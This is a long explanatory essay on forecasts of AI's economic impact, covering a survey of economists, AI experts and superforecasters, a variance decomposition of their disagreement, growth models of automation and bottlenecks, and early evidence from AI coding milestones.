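With rapid AI progress, AI experts expected much higher growth than economists did, but worse outcomes for workers. They put unemployment in 2050 at 8 per cent and labour's share of national income at 40 per cent, compared with the economists' 6 and 45 per cent. They also expected the typical household to have a lower income, $95,000 a year after inflation compared with the economists' $100,000. Two people may therefore disagree more about the lives of ordinary workers if they differ on how the gains will be shared as well as on growth.

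Respondents also forecast the share of working hours in which people would use generative AI, a fairly direct measure of diffusion. In 2024 the share was an estimated 3.35 per cent. Assuming rapid progress, economists expected it to reach 24.2 per cent in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050. They therefore expected people to work without generative AI for about three-quarters of working hours in 2030, even though AI in that scenario could outperform every freelance programmer, call-centre worker and bookkeeper.

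Superforecasters expected only 33 per cent of working hours to involve generative AI in 2050, but they expected faster growth than the economists did. They may have expected AI to bring large gains in a few industries. They may also have expected it to replace workers completely in some jobs, which would remove those hours from the count. The medians don't show which explanation is right.

If AI progresses rapidly, economists expected the share of the labour force in skilled trades and industry to fall to 8 per cent by 2050, and the share in office and professional work to stay at about 20 per cent. This is surprising, because AI has so far advanced faster at desk work than at physical work. Superforecasters expected office and professional work to shrink to 16 per cent, and AI experts expected it to shrink to 18 per cent. The economists also ranked occupations by their likely growth to 2030.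 Karger and colleagues found no relationship between these rankings and how exposed each occupation's tasks were to language models.

Economists and the public gave fairly similar economic forecasts but wanted different policies. Among economists, 72 per cent supported retraining for displaced workers. A guaranteed government job appealed to 14 per cent of economists and 57 per cent of the public. Some respondents thought that rapid progress would make a universal basic income inevitable, and several economists feared that AI would advance faster than workers could retrain.

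### Why economists expect modest growth

In their written explanations, economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to spread. Power stations, data centres and robot factories also take years to build. Some added that AI could not raise total output much while other work still depended on people. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars or climate change to offset part of the gains. Several doubted that any rich country could keep growing by more than 10 per cent a year, because none ever has.

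The adoption of electricity may be a poor guide to the rapid scenario. In that scenario, AI agents can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, so they could plan much of the reorganisation that firms would need. Firms would still need permits, customers and power, so some economists expect delays however capable AI is.

Some economists who forecast low growth still thought rapid AI progress could disrupt society. One thought it might lead to war, the misuse of biological weapons or a loss of control over AI, and so reduce growth to zero. Others worried about social unrest, or thought output would suffer if very large numbers of people stopped working. Some of those with the highest growth forecasts doubted that GDP, the standard measure of output, would still mean much. They pointed out that nobody knows whether economic activity in space would count, or whether the United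 States would still exist.

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the nearer growth question covers the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, so the median economist's 3.3 per cent is a forecast for a five-year period that ends before the milestone. It suggests that the economists expected some acceleration before the milestone, but it is weak evidence of what they expected the milestone itself to bring. The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are better evidence.

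### Disagreement within each group

The medians in the earlier table don't show how much forecasts varied within each group. The next table gives the range containing the middle half of each group's forecasts, assuming rapid progress by 2030.

| | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.0–4.5% | 50.0–60.0% |
| AI experts | 3.1–10.0% | 44.1–61.0% |
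| Superforecasters | 2.6–5.0% | 35.9–60.0% |
| Public | 3.1–7.0% | 50.0–63.0% |

About a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10 per cent or more (at 10 per cent, an economy doubles in seven years). Another quarter expected 3.1 per cent or less, which is below the economists' median. About a quarter of the superforecasters expected less than 36 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work, although the group's median was almost the same as the economists'. A person's group is therefore a poor predictor of the world that person expects.

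Individual respondents were also very uncertain. Under rapid progress, the median economist's 80 per cent range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 per cent. Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts and found a roughly one-in-seven chance that participation in 2050 would be below 45 per cent in that scenario. Changes that large would matter to a government even if it thought them unlikely.

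### Dividing the spread into four parts

Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to find out where the disagreement comes from. This method divides the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean, into shares and assigns each share to one source. They pooled the forecasts as if someone had picked an economist at random, used that economist's probabilities to decide whether AI progress was rapid, and then drawn a result from that economist's forecast for that case.

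They had asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only for the forecast without an assumption and for the rapid scenario. They therefore combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one and inferred each person's forecast for it from the other answers. The formula is:

V(Y) = E[V(Y|R,I)] + E[V(E[Y|R,I]|R)] + E[V(E[Y|R]|I)] + V(E[E[Y|R]|I])

V means variance and E means average. Y is the outcome (such as growth), R is whether AI progress is rapid, and I is the forecaster. The table explains the four terms in the same order and gives their shares for the economists.

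| Source of the spread | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

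Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty and would remain even if they all held the same views. Karger and colleagues base their conclusion on the two kinds of disagreement between economists. For growth to 2030, disagreement about the outcome within a scenario accounts for 16.1 per cent of the spread, and disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.3 per cent. The pattern is the same for AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

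A small example shows how the calculation works. Farah and Gustav both give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and expect 2 per cent growth without it. If it happens, Farah expects 6 per cent growth and Gustav 3 per cent, so they disagree only about its economic effects. Hana and Ivan both expect 4.5 per cent growth with rapid progress and 2 per cent without it, but Hana gives it a 10 per cent chance and Ivan 30 per cent, so they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose that each person's uncertainty about growth has a variance of 1 within each scenario.

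In the rapid scenario, Farah's and Gustav's growth forecasts are each 1.5 points from their average of 4.5 per cent. The scenario has a 20 per cent chance, so their disagreement contributes 0.2 × 1.5², or 0.45. Hana's and Ivan's probabilities are each 0.1 from their average of 0.2, and growth differs by 2.5 points between the scenarios, so Hana and Ivan's disagreement contributes 0.1² × 2.5², or about 0.06.

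| | Farah and Gustav | Hana and Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall growth forecasts | 2.8% and 2.2% | 2.25% and 2.75% |
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 0.45 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0 | 0.06 |
| Total variance | 2.45 | 2.00 |

The calculation correctly identifies what each pair disagrees about, but it measures the two disagreements on different scales. Farah's and Gustav's overall forecasts are 0.6 points apart and Hana's and Ivan's are 0.5 points apart, yet the calculation makes Farah and Gustav's disagreement about seven times as large. This is because it measures their disagreement inside the rapid scenario, where they are 3 points apart, but measures Hana and Ivan's by how much it changes their overall forecasts. Using the variance of the overall forecasts for both pairs would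 give 0.09 and 0.06.

The result still holds for the real economists despite this problem. About two-thirds of their disagreement about growth to 2030 within scenarios came from the combined slow and moderate scenario. They thought that scenario 86 per cent likely, so disagreement within it carries over almost fully to their overall forecasts. A rough calculation from the published shares suggests that, on an equal scale, disagreement about outcomes would still be at least thirty times as large as disagreement about the chance of rapid progress.

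### Does the finding contradict Cunningham?

Cunningham wrote in his post that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI capabilities would advance, and less over AI's current economic impact, the speed of adoption or how well AI services could replace human ones. Karger and colleagues acknowledge some support for this in the research on growth. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, has much weaker systems in mind than economists who model explosive growth do.

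The economists in the survey disagreed about the chance of rapid progress, with a quarter putting it at 6.7 per cent or less and a quarter at 20 per cent or more. The published shares imply that, on average, they expected rapid progress to raise growth to 2030 by only about one percentage point. Two economists who gave probabilities of 6.7 and 20 per cent but agreed on everything else would therefore differ by 0.13 points in their overall growth forecasts. Forecasts of growth within the rapid scenario varied much more, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent.

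Disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is would matter more among people who expect it to have much larger effects. If two people agreed that rapid progress would add 20 percentage points to growth, the same difference in probability would put their overall forecasts 2.7 points apart. Cunningham may therefore be right about the most prominent forecasters, some of whom expect explosive growth, even if he is wrong about a typical economist. Karger and colleagues say their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations of AI progress.

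### Disagreement about AI that looks economic

As in METR's pilot, people who assume the same scenario may picture different AI. One economist might imagine brilliant software but clumsy robots, while another imagines everything in the description of rapid progress. If the first therefore expects more people to have jobs in 2050, the calculation would count this as a disagreement about the economy. Two people could also read the description the same way and still disagree about how far beyond it AI will go.

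Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it had little effect. When respondents' written explanations departed from a scenario, they usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. This is reassuring about AI in 2030 but much less so for the forecasts about 2050, because the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI after 2030. By 2050, AI might have stalled or become far more capable than anything in the rapid scenario.

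The results are consistent with this concern. Among economists, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6 per cent of the spread in forecasts of labour force participation for 2030 and 39.7 per cent for 2050. Among AI experts, the share rises from 15.5 to 61.7 per cent. Adoption and government policy also become harder to predict over a longer period, so not all of the increase comes from disagreement about AI capabilities, but the calculation attributes none of it to that. A follow-up survey could test the concern by describing AI in 2040 as well as in 2030.

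Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides some disagreement about AI even in 2030. Economists' probabilities for slow progress ranged from 16.8 per cent at the lower quartile to 60 per cent at the upper. This probably has little effect on the growth forecasts. If everyone accepted the median forecasts of 2.0 per cent growth with slow progress and 2.6 per cent with moderate progress, someone who thought slow progress twice as likely as moderate would expect 2.2 per cent for the combined scenario, and someone who thought moderate progress four times as likely as slow would expect about 2.5 per cent. That is a difference of about 0.3 points. The published shares imply a gap of about 0.7 points between the upper and lower quartiles of the economists' actual forecasts for the combined scenario, so most of their disagreement must have another source.

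Some of that disagreement may have nothing to do with AI. An economist who expects a trade war will forecast lower growth in all three scenarios, which adds to the measured disagreement within each scenario. A better test of disagreement about AI's effects is whether forecasts spread out as AI becomes more capable, and they do. The middle half of the economists' forecasts for participation in 2050 covers 3.5 points with slow progress, from 57.1 to 60.6 per cent, and 10 points with rapid progress. The economists seem to disagree substantially about what very capable AI would do, although the survey provides weaker support for the claim that disagreement about AI itself hardly matters.

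### How the survey's design affects the answers

Before respondents gave their own probabilities for the scenarios, the survey showed them the average probabilities from experts on LEAP: 29.8 per cent for slow progress, 47.9 per cent for moderate and 22.3 per cent for rapid. Seeing these figures probably brought some answers closer together, which would make disagreement about AI look smaller than it was. The economists' average for rapid progress was well below LEAP's, so they did not simply copy the figures.

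The survey also showed graphs of past growth and employment beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those past figures. If so, the forecasts may understate the effect respondents expected AI to have on growth and employment. Disagreement about AI would also appear to matter less than it does, because the calculation gives that disagreement little weight when growth forecasts are similar in every scenario. Showing the graphs to only a random half of respondents would reveal how much the graphs affect the forecasts.

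Removing inconsistent answers may also bias the results. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30 per cent chance, expects 6 per cent growth with it and 3 per cent overall, and says that growth will probably be within about one percentage point of 3 per cent. These figures imply growth of about 1.7 per cent without rapid progress. But if growth could be either 1.7 or 6 per cent, the likely range must be much wider than the one given, and the calculation would leave this person out. The calculation excluded 7 per cent of economists' forecasts for growth to 2030, 16 per cent of those for the late 2040s and 22 per cent of AI experts' forecasts for growth to 2030. People who think rapid progress is likely and would change growth a lot are especially easy to exclude in this way, and their forecasts depend most on AI.

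Karger and colleagues also capped extreme values so that a few forecasts would not dominate the variance. They counted growth above 10 per cent a year as 10 per cent, although some experts expected much more. This hides the disagreement between forecasts of 12 and 30 per cent. It also makes the rapid scenario look less different from the others, which reduces the weight on disagreement about AI. It is therefore unclear whether the cap hides more disagreement about growth or about AI.

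### Who took part

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them, or 3 per cent, completed the survey. The final sample of 121 excludes respondents who did not meet the entry criteria. It includes only two of the well-known economists targeted by the invitations. About a quarter of the economists had more than twenty years' experience, compared with 57 per cent of those invited, and a larger share worked in Europe.

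To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented economists, with the most heavily weighted answer counting about thirteen times as much as the least. Under rapid progress, the weights lowered the median forecast for growth in the late 2040s from 4.0 to 3.5 per cent, and for labour force participation in 2050 from 58 to 55 per cent. More experienced and North American economists therefore seem to expect rapid AI progress to bring less growth, but also to leave fewer people working or looking for work. The estimate of 10 million lost workers probably depends partly on the answers of a few heavily weighted economists.

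LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice the 10 per cent median in the main survey. Yet both groups forecast overall growth of 2.5 per cent to 2030, and participation of 55 per cent in 2050 with rapid progress. LEAP's economists expected slightly more growth in the late 2040s, at 3.0 per cent overall and 4.0 per cent with rapid progress. These results support Karger and colleagues' view that economists can change their minds about AI without changing their economic forecasts much.

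LEAP also included 51 computer scientists, whom the main survey had not recruited as a separate group. They thought rapid progress was less likely than LEAP's economists did, giving it a 15 per cent chance, but expected it to have much larger effects. Their median forecasts under rapid progress were 5.5 per cent growth in the late 2040s and 50 per cent labour force participation in 2050. About a quarter expected participation of 30 per cent or less, meaning that fewer than one in three adults would be working or looking for a job.

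## Growth models: how the same automation can yield slow or explosive growth

Some economic models of full automation predict growth eight or nine times as fast as the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected from rapid AI progress. People using growth models can agree exactly about which work AI can do and still predict growth rates that far apart. Much of the gap can come from one number, which describes how well plenty of cheap, automated work can make up for a shortage of everything else.

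Economists call growth explosive when it is about ten times the normal rate in rich countries today. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define it as world output in a year being at least 30 per cent above its previous peak. At that rate output doubles in less than three years.

### The production function

A production function is a rule that gives total output for any combination of inputs. Models of AI and growth usually treat the economy as a long list of tasks and combine them with a constant-elasticity production function:

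Y = (a₁y₁ʳ + a₂y₂ʳ + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is total output and y₁ is how much of the first task gets done, both measured relative to today. The weight a₁ is that task's share of all spending today, and the weights add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which the use of one task rises relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 per cent.

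At an elasticity of 1, a task that becomes 1 per cent cheaper gets about 1 per cent more use, so spending on it stays the same. Below 1, use rises by less than the price falls, so spending shifts from the cheap task to the tasks that are still expensive. For example, a restaurant whose kitchen becomes a hundred times faster cannot serve a hundred times as many meals with the same waiters and tables.

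Suppose AI makes 90 per cent of tasks 100 times as productive, the other 10 per cent don't change, and every worker stays in the same task. When the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes the product of each task's output raised to the power of its weight. When the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1.

Elasticity of 1: 100^0.9 × 1^0.1 = 63

Elasticity of 0.5: 1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 100 + 0.1 ÷ 1) = 9.2

Output therefore rises 63-fold in one case and about 9-fold in the other, although AI has improved the same tasks by the same amount. At an elasticity of 0.5, the tenth of tasks that AI has not improved now takes 92 per cent of all spending. Because these tasks are the bottleneck, even infinite productivity in the others could not raise output more than tenfold.

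If AI improves 99 per cent of tasks instead of 90 per cent, output rises about 95-fold at an elasticity of 1 and 50-fold at 0.5. Improving the additional 9 per cent of tasks multiplies output by 1.5 at an elasticity of 1 and by 5.5 at 0.5, so the last tasks add more to output when bottlenecks are stronger.

The result also depends on whether workers can move between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, just over half of all workers would end up in the tenth of tasks that AI had not improved, if they were able and free to do that work. At an elasticity of 1, they would have no reason to move, because spending on each task would not change. The table shows how many times larger output becomes, and also covers the lower elasticity of 0.3 that some economists prefer.

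| | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of tasks improved, workers stay | 63 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 90% of tasks improved, workers move | 63 | 28 | 17 |
| 99% of tasks improved, workers stay | 95 | 50 | 7.2 |
| 99% of tasks improved, workers move | 95 | 84 | 73 |

Published papers also differ on whether inputs freed by automation move into the remaining tasks, which makes their results easy to misread. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a formula for the gain from infinite productivity in some tasks, assuming all other inputs stay where they are. For 90 per cent of tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, the gain is tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu let the freed inputs move into the remaining tasks and get a hundredfold gain for the same share of tasks and elasticity.

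These figures are all one-off gains, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A 9.2-fold gain means growth of 25 per cent a year if it takes ten years, but 4.5 per cent a year if it takes fifty. Even with strong bottlenecks, the economy could therefore grow very fast for a while if AI improves most tasks quickly enough.

### Acemoglu's small number

The best-known low estimate, from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), does not depend on bottlenecks. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the economy's productivity gain equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI could meaningfully affect about 4.6 per cent of American tasks within a decade, with an average gain of about 14 per cent. Multiplying these gives his forecast that AI will raise productivity by 0.66 per cent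 over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

With the same figures, the production function gives a gain of about 0.6 per cent whether the elasticity is 1 or 0.5, because bottlenecks barely matter when the change is so small. Disagreements with Acemoglu's number are therefore mostly about what AI will be able to do and how many firms will use it.

Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate. CEPR's *Will AI transform economic growth?*, the notes to an economics podcast, reports that Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia considers his estimate a reasonable description of the AI that existed in 2024.

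The multiplication also fails for much larger changes. If AI cut the cost of 90 per cent of tasks by 99 per cent, the multiplication would give a gain of 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 per cent, while the production function gives 9-fold or 63-fold.

Korinek, the Stanford economist Charles Jones and colleagues have since put the rival expectations into a single model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). They keep the elasticity at 0.5 and vary how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. They do not say how likely each scenario is.

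| Scenario | American GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

The modest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy is growing by 15 per cent a year by then. The largest effect is twenty times the smallest, and none of that difference comes from the elasticity. So up to 2030, assumptions about AI and its adoption alone can produce almost the whole range of published forecasts.

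### Weak links

Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for essential tasks that hold back the rest. Computers can calculate very quickly, he writes, but people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

In 2019, Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest form of automation. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe that work, AI that automates research could make growth explode, but an economy could also automate nearly everything and still grow slowly, because the tasks that resist improvement would hold it back. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

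Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how strong this effect is. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, partly based on the history of computing. A computer chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income going to owners of information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen.

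With an elasticity that low, even very capable AI has a small immediate effect. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all the cognitive work people do, which they put at a third of the economy, and find that output would rise by only about 18 per cent. That figure again assumes that nothing else changes. If all the inputs freed from cognitive work could move into the remaining tasks, the gain would be closer to 80 per cent.

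They then ran two simulations of the future. In the first, machines across the economy keep improving relative to people at the average rate for American business since 1950, which they put at 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the second, machines across the economy improve relative to people at the computer industry's rate of 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model must stop describing the economy well at some point before then.

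Long-run growth depends on whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. If about 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve at them, about 0.5 per cent a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the simulation based on American business as a whole, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years.

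The historical measurements behind this are uncertain. No statistics record which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation had gone only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum amount by which machines improved faster than people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers mainly to weak links. That explanation fits Jones and Tonetti better than it fits Acemoglu, and weak links are only part of the dispute between Jones and his critics. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because the blogger expects automation earlier than Jones does.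 The post quotes 13 per cent for Jones's fastest case, which is higher than the figure in the March draft, though that draft warns that its numbers may change.

### When output buys more workers

An economy today can use part of its output to build more factories, software and vehicles, but it cannot produce more workers this way. Each additional machine adds less output if the number of workers does not grow too. AI and robots that could do nearly every job would remove this limit, because the economy could build its workers as well. Larger output would pay for more machines, which would produce still more output.

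Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, begin with the extreme case in which machines can replace people perfectly. Suppose a machine can build one copy of itself in a year, the economy reinvests 20 per cent of its output, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. The number of machines then grows by 15 per cent a year. If better designs let each machine build two copies a year, it grows by 35 per cent. Steady improvement in the machines therefore keeps raising the growth rate.

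New ideas make the feedback stronger, since AI systems could also do research. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating if:

b + e > 1

Here b is the percentage by which output rises when everything the economy can build or buy increases by 1 per cent, with technology held constant. The parameter e is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 per cent. They take e to be about 0.32, based on research on the United States that allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

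Without AI workers, b is roughly the share of income that goes to capital, about 0.35. The total is then 0.67, and doubling investment in machines and research raises output only about 1.6-fold. Each round of reinvestment adds less than the one before, so growth does not become explosive. If AI could do all work, b would be about 1 and the total 1.32. The same doubling would then raise output 2.5-fold, and each round of reinvestment would make a larger one possible. The condition has the same form as the one Cunningham and colleagues give for AI research, but applies to the whole economy.

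Another calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu leaves out new ideas. They put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000 at 2023 prices, based on rough estimates of how much computing a human brain does. At that cost, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by 30 per cent a year just by adding AI workers. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they estimate, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But the price of computing hardware halves about every two and a half years, so it would fall 16-fold in a decade. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots.

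Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) traces this loop in more detail. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. Developers use some of it to train AI that can do more kinds of task, and some to run more copies on the tasks AI can already do. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Users can change the assumptions, including the elasticity and whether displaced workers all find other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. The model does not treat manual work separately and leaves out shortages of training data, so it may miss some of the bottlenecks that matter most to sceptics.

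Jones and Tonetti's model contains a feedback loop too, since automation leads to more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. Even in their slower simulation, if the tasks that need people dwindle towards zero without quite disappearing, growth ends up near 19 per cent a year, though only after a very long time. They disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu mainly about how soon AI will replace people in enough tasks for this feedback to dominate growth.

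Growth also depends on which part of the economy AI automates. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly accelerate growth in almost any standard model, but that automating research alone might not. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, even with extreme change, because research still depends on physical tasks. They say this estimate is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some ways research speeds up automation. An AI system that matched human researchers, the milestone in METR's pilot, could therefore arrive well before it noticeably affects economic growth.

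### What could keep growth below 30 per cent

Even Erdil and Besiroglu consider physical work one of the more convincing obstacles to explosive growth. If robots need far more computing and data than office software does, decades could pass between AI's first large economic effects and full automation. They reply that research on AI progress suggests a delay of 30 to 40 years at most, and that automating the last tasks brings the largest gains.

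A simple calculation supports the second part of that reply. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of today's tasks every year and become infinitely productive at them, the elasticity is 0.5 and workers move freely between tasks. Output grows by 2 per cent in the first year and by 4 per cent when half of the tasks remain. When a tenth remain it grows by 23 per cent, and when a twentieth remain, by 56 per cent. Growth would look ordinary for most of this process, so people could not tell from it whether machines would eventually take over the last tenth of tasks.

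Energy and land set a limit that is still far away. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. They also calculate long-run growth if natural resources keep taking 5 per cent of income. It equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to things the economy cannot make more of. Today these include people, and the share is about 67 per cent, so technical progress of 1 per cent a year supports growth of 1.5 per cent. After full automation, only the 5 per cent for natural resources would remain, and the same progress would support growth of 20 per cent. This result assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between resources and everything else. If the elasticity were lower, resources would take a growing share of income and eventually stop the acceleration.

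The superforecasters in METR's pilot raised a different problem with energy, the speed at which new supply can be built. Growth of 30 per cent a year would require energy supply to double about every two and a half years unless the economy used energy more efficiently. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that China grew by about 10 per cent a year for long periods and once by about 15 per cent, so the world would only have to double China's best rate, with AI to help. However, China could import machines and copy methods from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do. *GATE* allows for such delays by making investment more expensive when it grows quickly. It can also include doubts about whether AI will pay off, which would reduce investment.

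Regulation could create weak links where the technology has none. If hospitals and courts had to keep a person in charge of every decision, those tasks would limit output however good AI became. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would have to cooperate for decades while giving up enormous gains. They point out that from the 1780s to the 1840s England tried to keep its industrial methods to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers defeated the bans. However, those bans were meant to stop technology from spreading to other countries, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a country can slow the use of AI at home, as many already do with new medicines.

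Erdil and Besiroglu think each of these objections is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, yet they see only about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Erdil expects automation to take longer than *AI 2027* forecasts, but he takes seriously a larger economic effect than most economists do.

### Who would gain

People who agree about growth may still expect very different outcomes for workers. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if machines eventually do everything, all income goes to the owners of machines. If a few essential tasks always need people, all income eventually goes to workers, because machines become so plentiful that their owners earn almost nothing from them. A difference of a few per cent in the tasks machines can do therefore changes who receives the income.

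Trammell and Korinek explain that wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls towards zero, if output grows fast enough and people remain useful in ways that machines are not. Wages can also fall, for instance if investors stop equipping human workers because robots give a better return.

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the effects of AI are uneven by 2030. Wages in office and professional work are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. Wages in all other occupations, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent.

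Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Jones thinks the dangers of AI may arrive sooner than its economic benefits. He reasons that an economy must strengthen nearly all its links to grow much faster, but an attacker has to break only one.

### What data could narrow the dispute

Some of the disputed quantities describe AI, and others describe how an economy responds to it.

| Disputed quantity | Mainly about | Values in use | Evidence that would help |
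|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI changes, and how much | AI and its adoption | 4.6% of tasks in ten years (Acemoglu); almost half of cognitive work by 2030 (Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario) | Trials that compare firms or workers with and without AI |
| Tasks that always need people | AI, robots and the law | None or 3% (Jones and Tonetti) | Progress on the hardest physical and personal tasks |
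| Elasticity between tasks | The economy | 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti); 0.5 (Korinek and colleagues) | Changes in spending when one kind of work becomes much cheaper |
| Movement of displaced workers | The economy | All or none (*GATE*) | Later jobs and pay of people who lose work to AI |
| Effect of research effort on technology | The economy | 0.32 (Erdil and Besiroglu) | Research spending and later productivity growth, by industry |

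Economists have many estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, but they disagree about what these imply for tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from one such study. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high for tasks, because firms also give machines new tasks when machines become cheaper, which makes the economy look more flexible than it is with a fixed set of automated tasks. If productivity became infinite in 90 per cent of tasks and workers could move to the rest, output would rise 27-fold with an elasticity of 0.3 and 100-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. Either gain would transform the economy if it came within twenty years, so the exact elasticity matters less to someone who expects nearly complete automation soon.

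Figures for total output may be among the last to show who is right. Korinek and colleagues observe that AI's muted effects on employment so far fit both their modest scenario and the beginning of a more extreme one, since almost all of the difference between the two comes after 2027. Prices and pay could give an earlier signal. If weak links strongly limit growth, spending on the work that AI makes cheap should shrink as a share of the economy, as it did for computers, while electricians and carers become more expensive. If spending on AI and the work it does keeps rising as a share even as its price collapses, the elasticity is probably higher than Jones and Tonetti assume.

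## Coding milestones reached in 2025 and 2026, and what else had changed

Programming is the work that AI has changed most so far, so it allows an early comparison between what people expected around a milestone and what happened. By spring 2026, AI was writing most of the code at some companies. Programmers' output had risen, but much less than AI's share of the code might suggest, and total use of new apps had not increased.

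### What Amodei expected to come with the milestone

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). His forecast, which was widely quoted, did not specify whose code he meant.

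He also expected that when AI reached this milestone, programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, design it, combine it with other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as it was bad at some of these tasks. He expected it to take over those remaining tasks later, which he called "little islands", and eventually to do everything people can do, in every industry.

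Fortune (2025) presented the same forecast as a threat to thousands of software jobs, but noted that technology leaders disagreed about the timing and effects. A reader who accepted Amodei's date could therefore expect either more productive programmers or fewer of them, and Amodei himself expected both, at different times.

He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two. But he was not sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code", where AI had gone beyond the level of professionals.

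### SWE-bench Verified and its broken tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real Python projects on GitHub. An AI system has to fix each problem so that the program passes a set of tests. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from the AI Digest survey, which included this benchmark. The best score was 55 per cent when the survey opened and 71.7 per cent soon afterwards. The median forecast was 88 per cent, and the actual result was 80.9 per cent.

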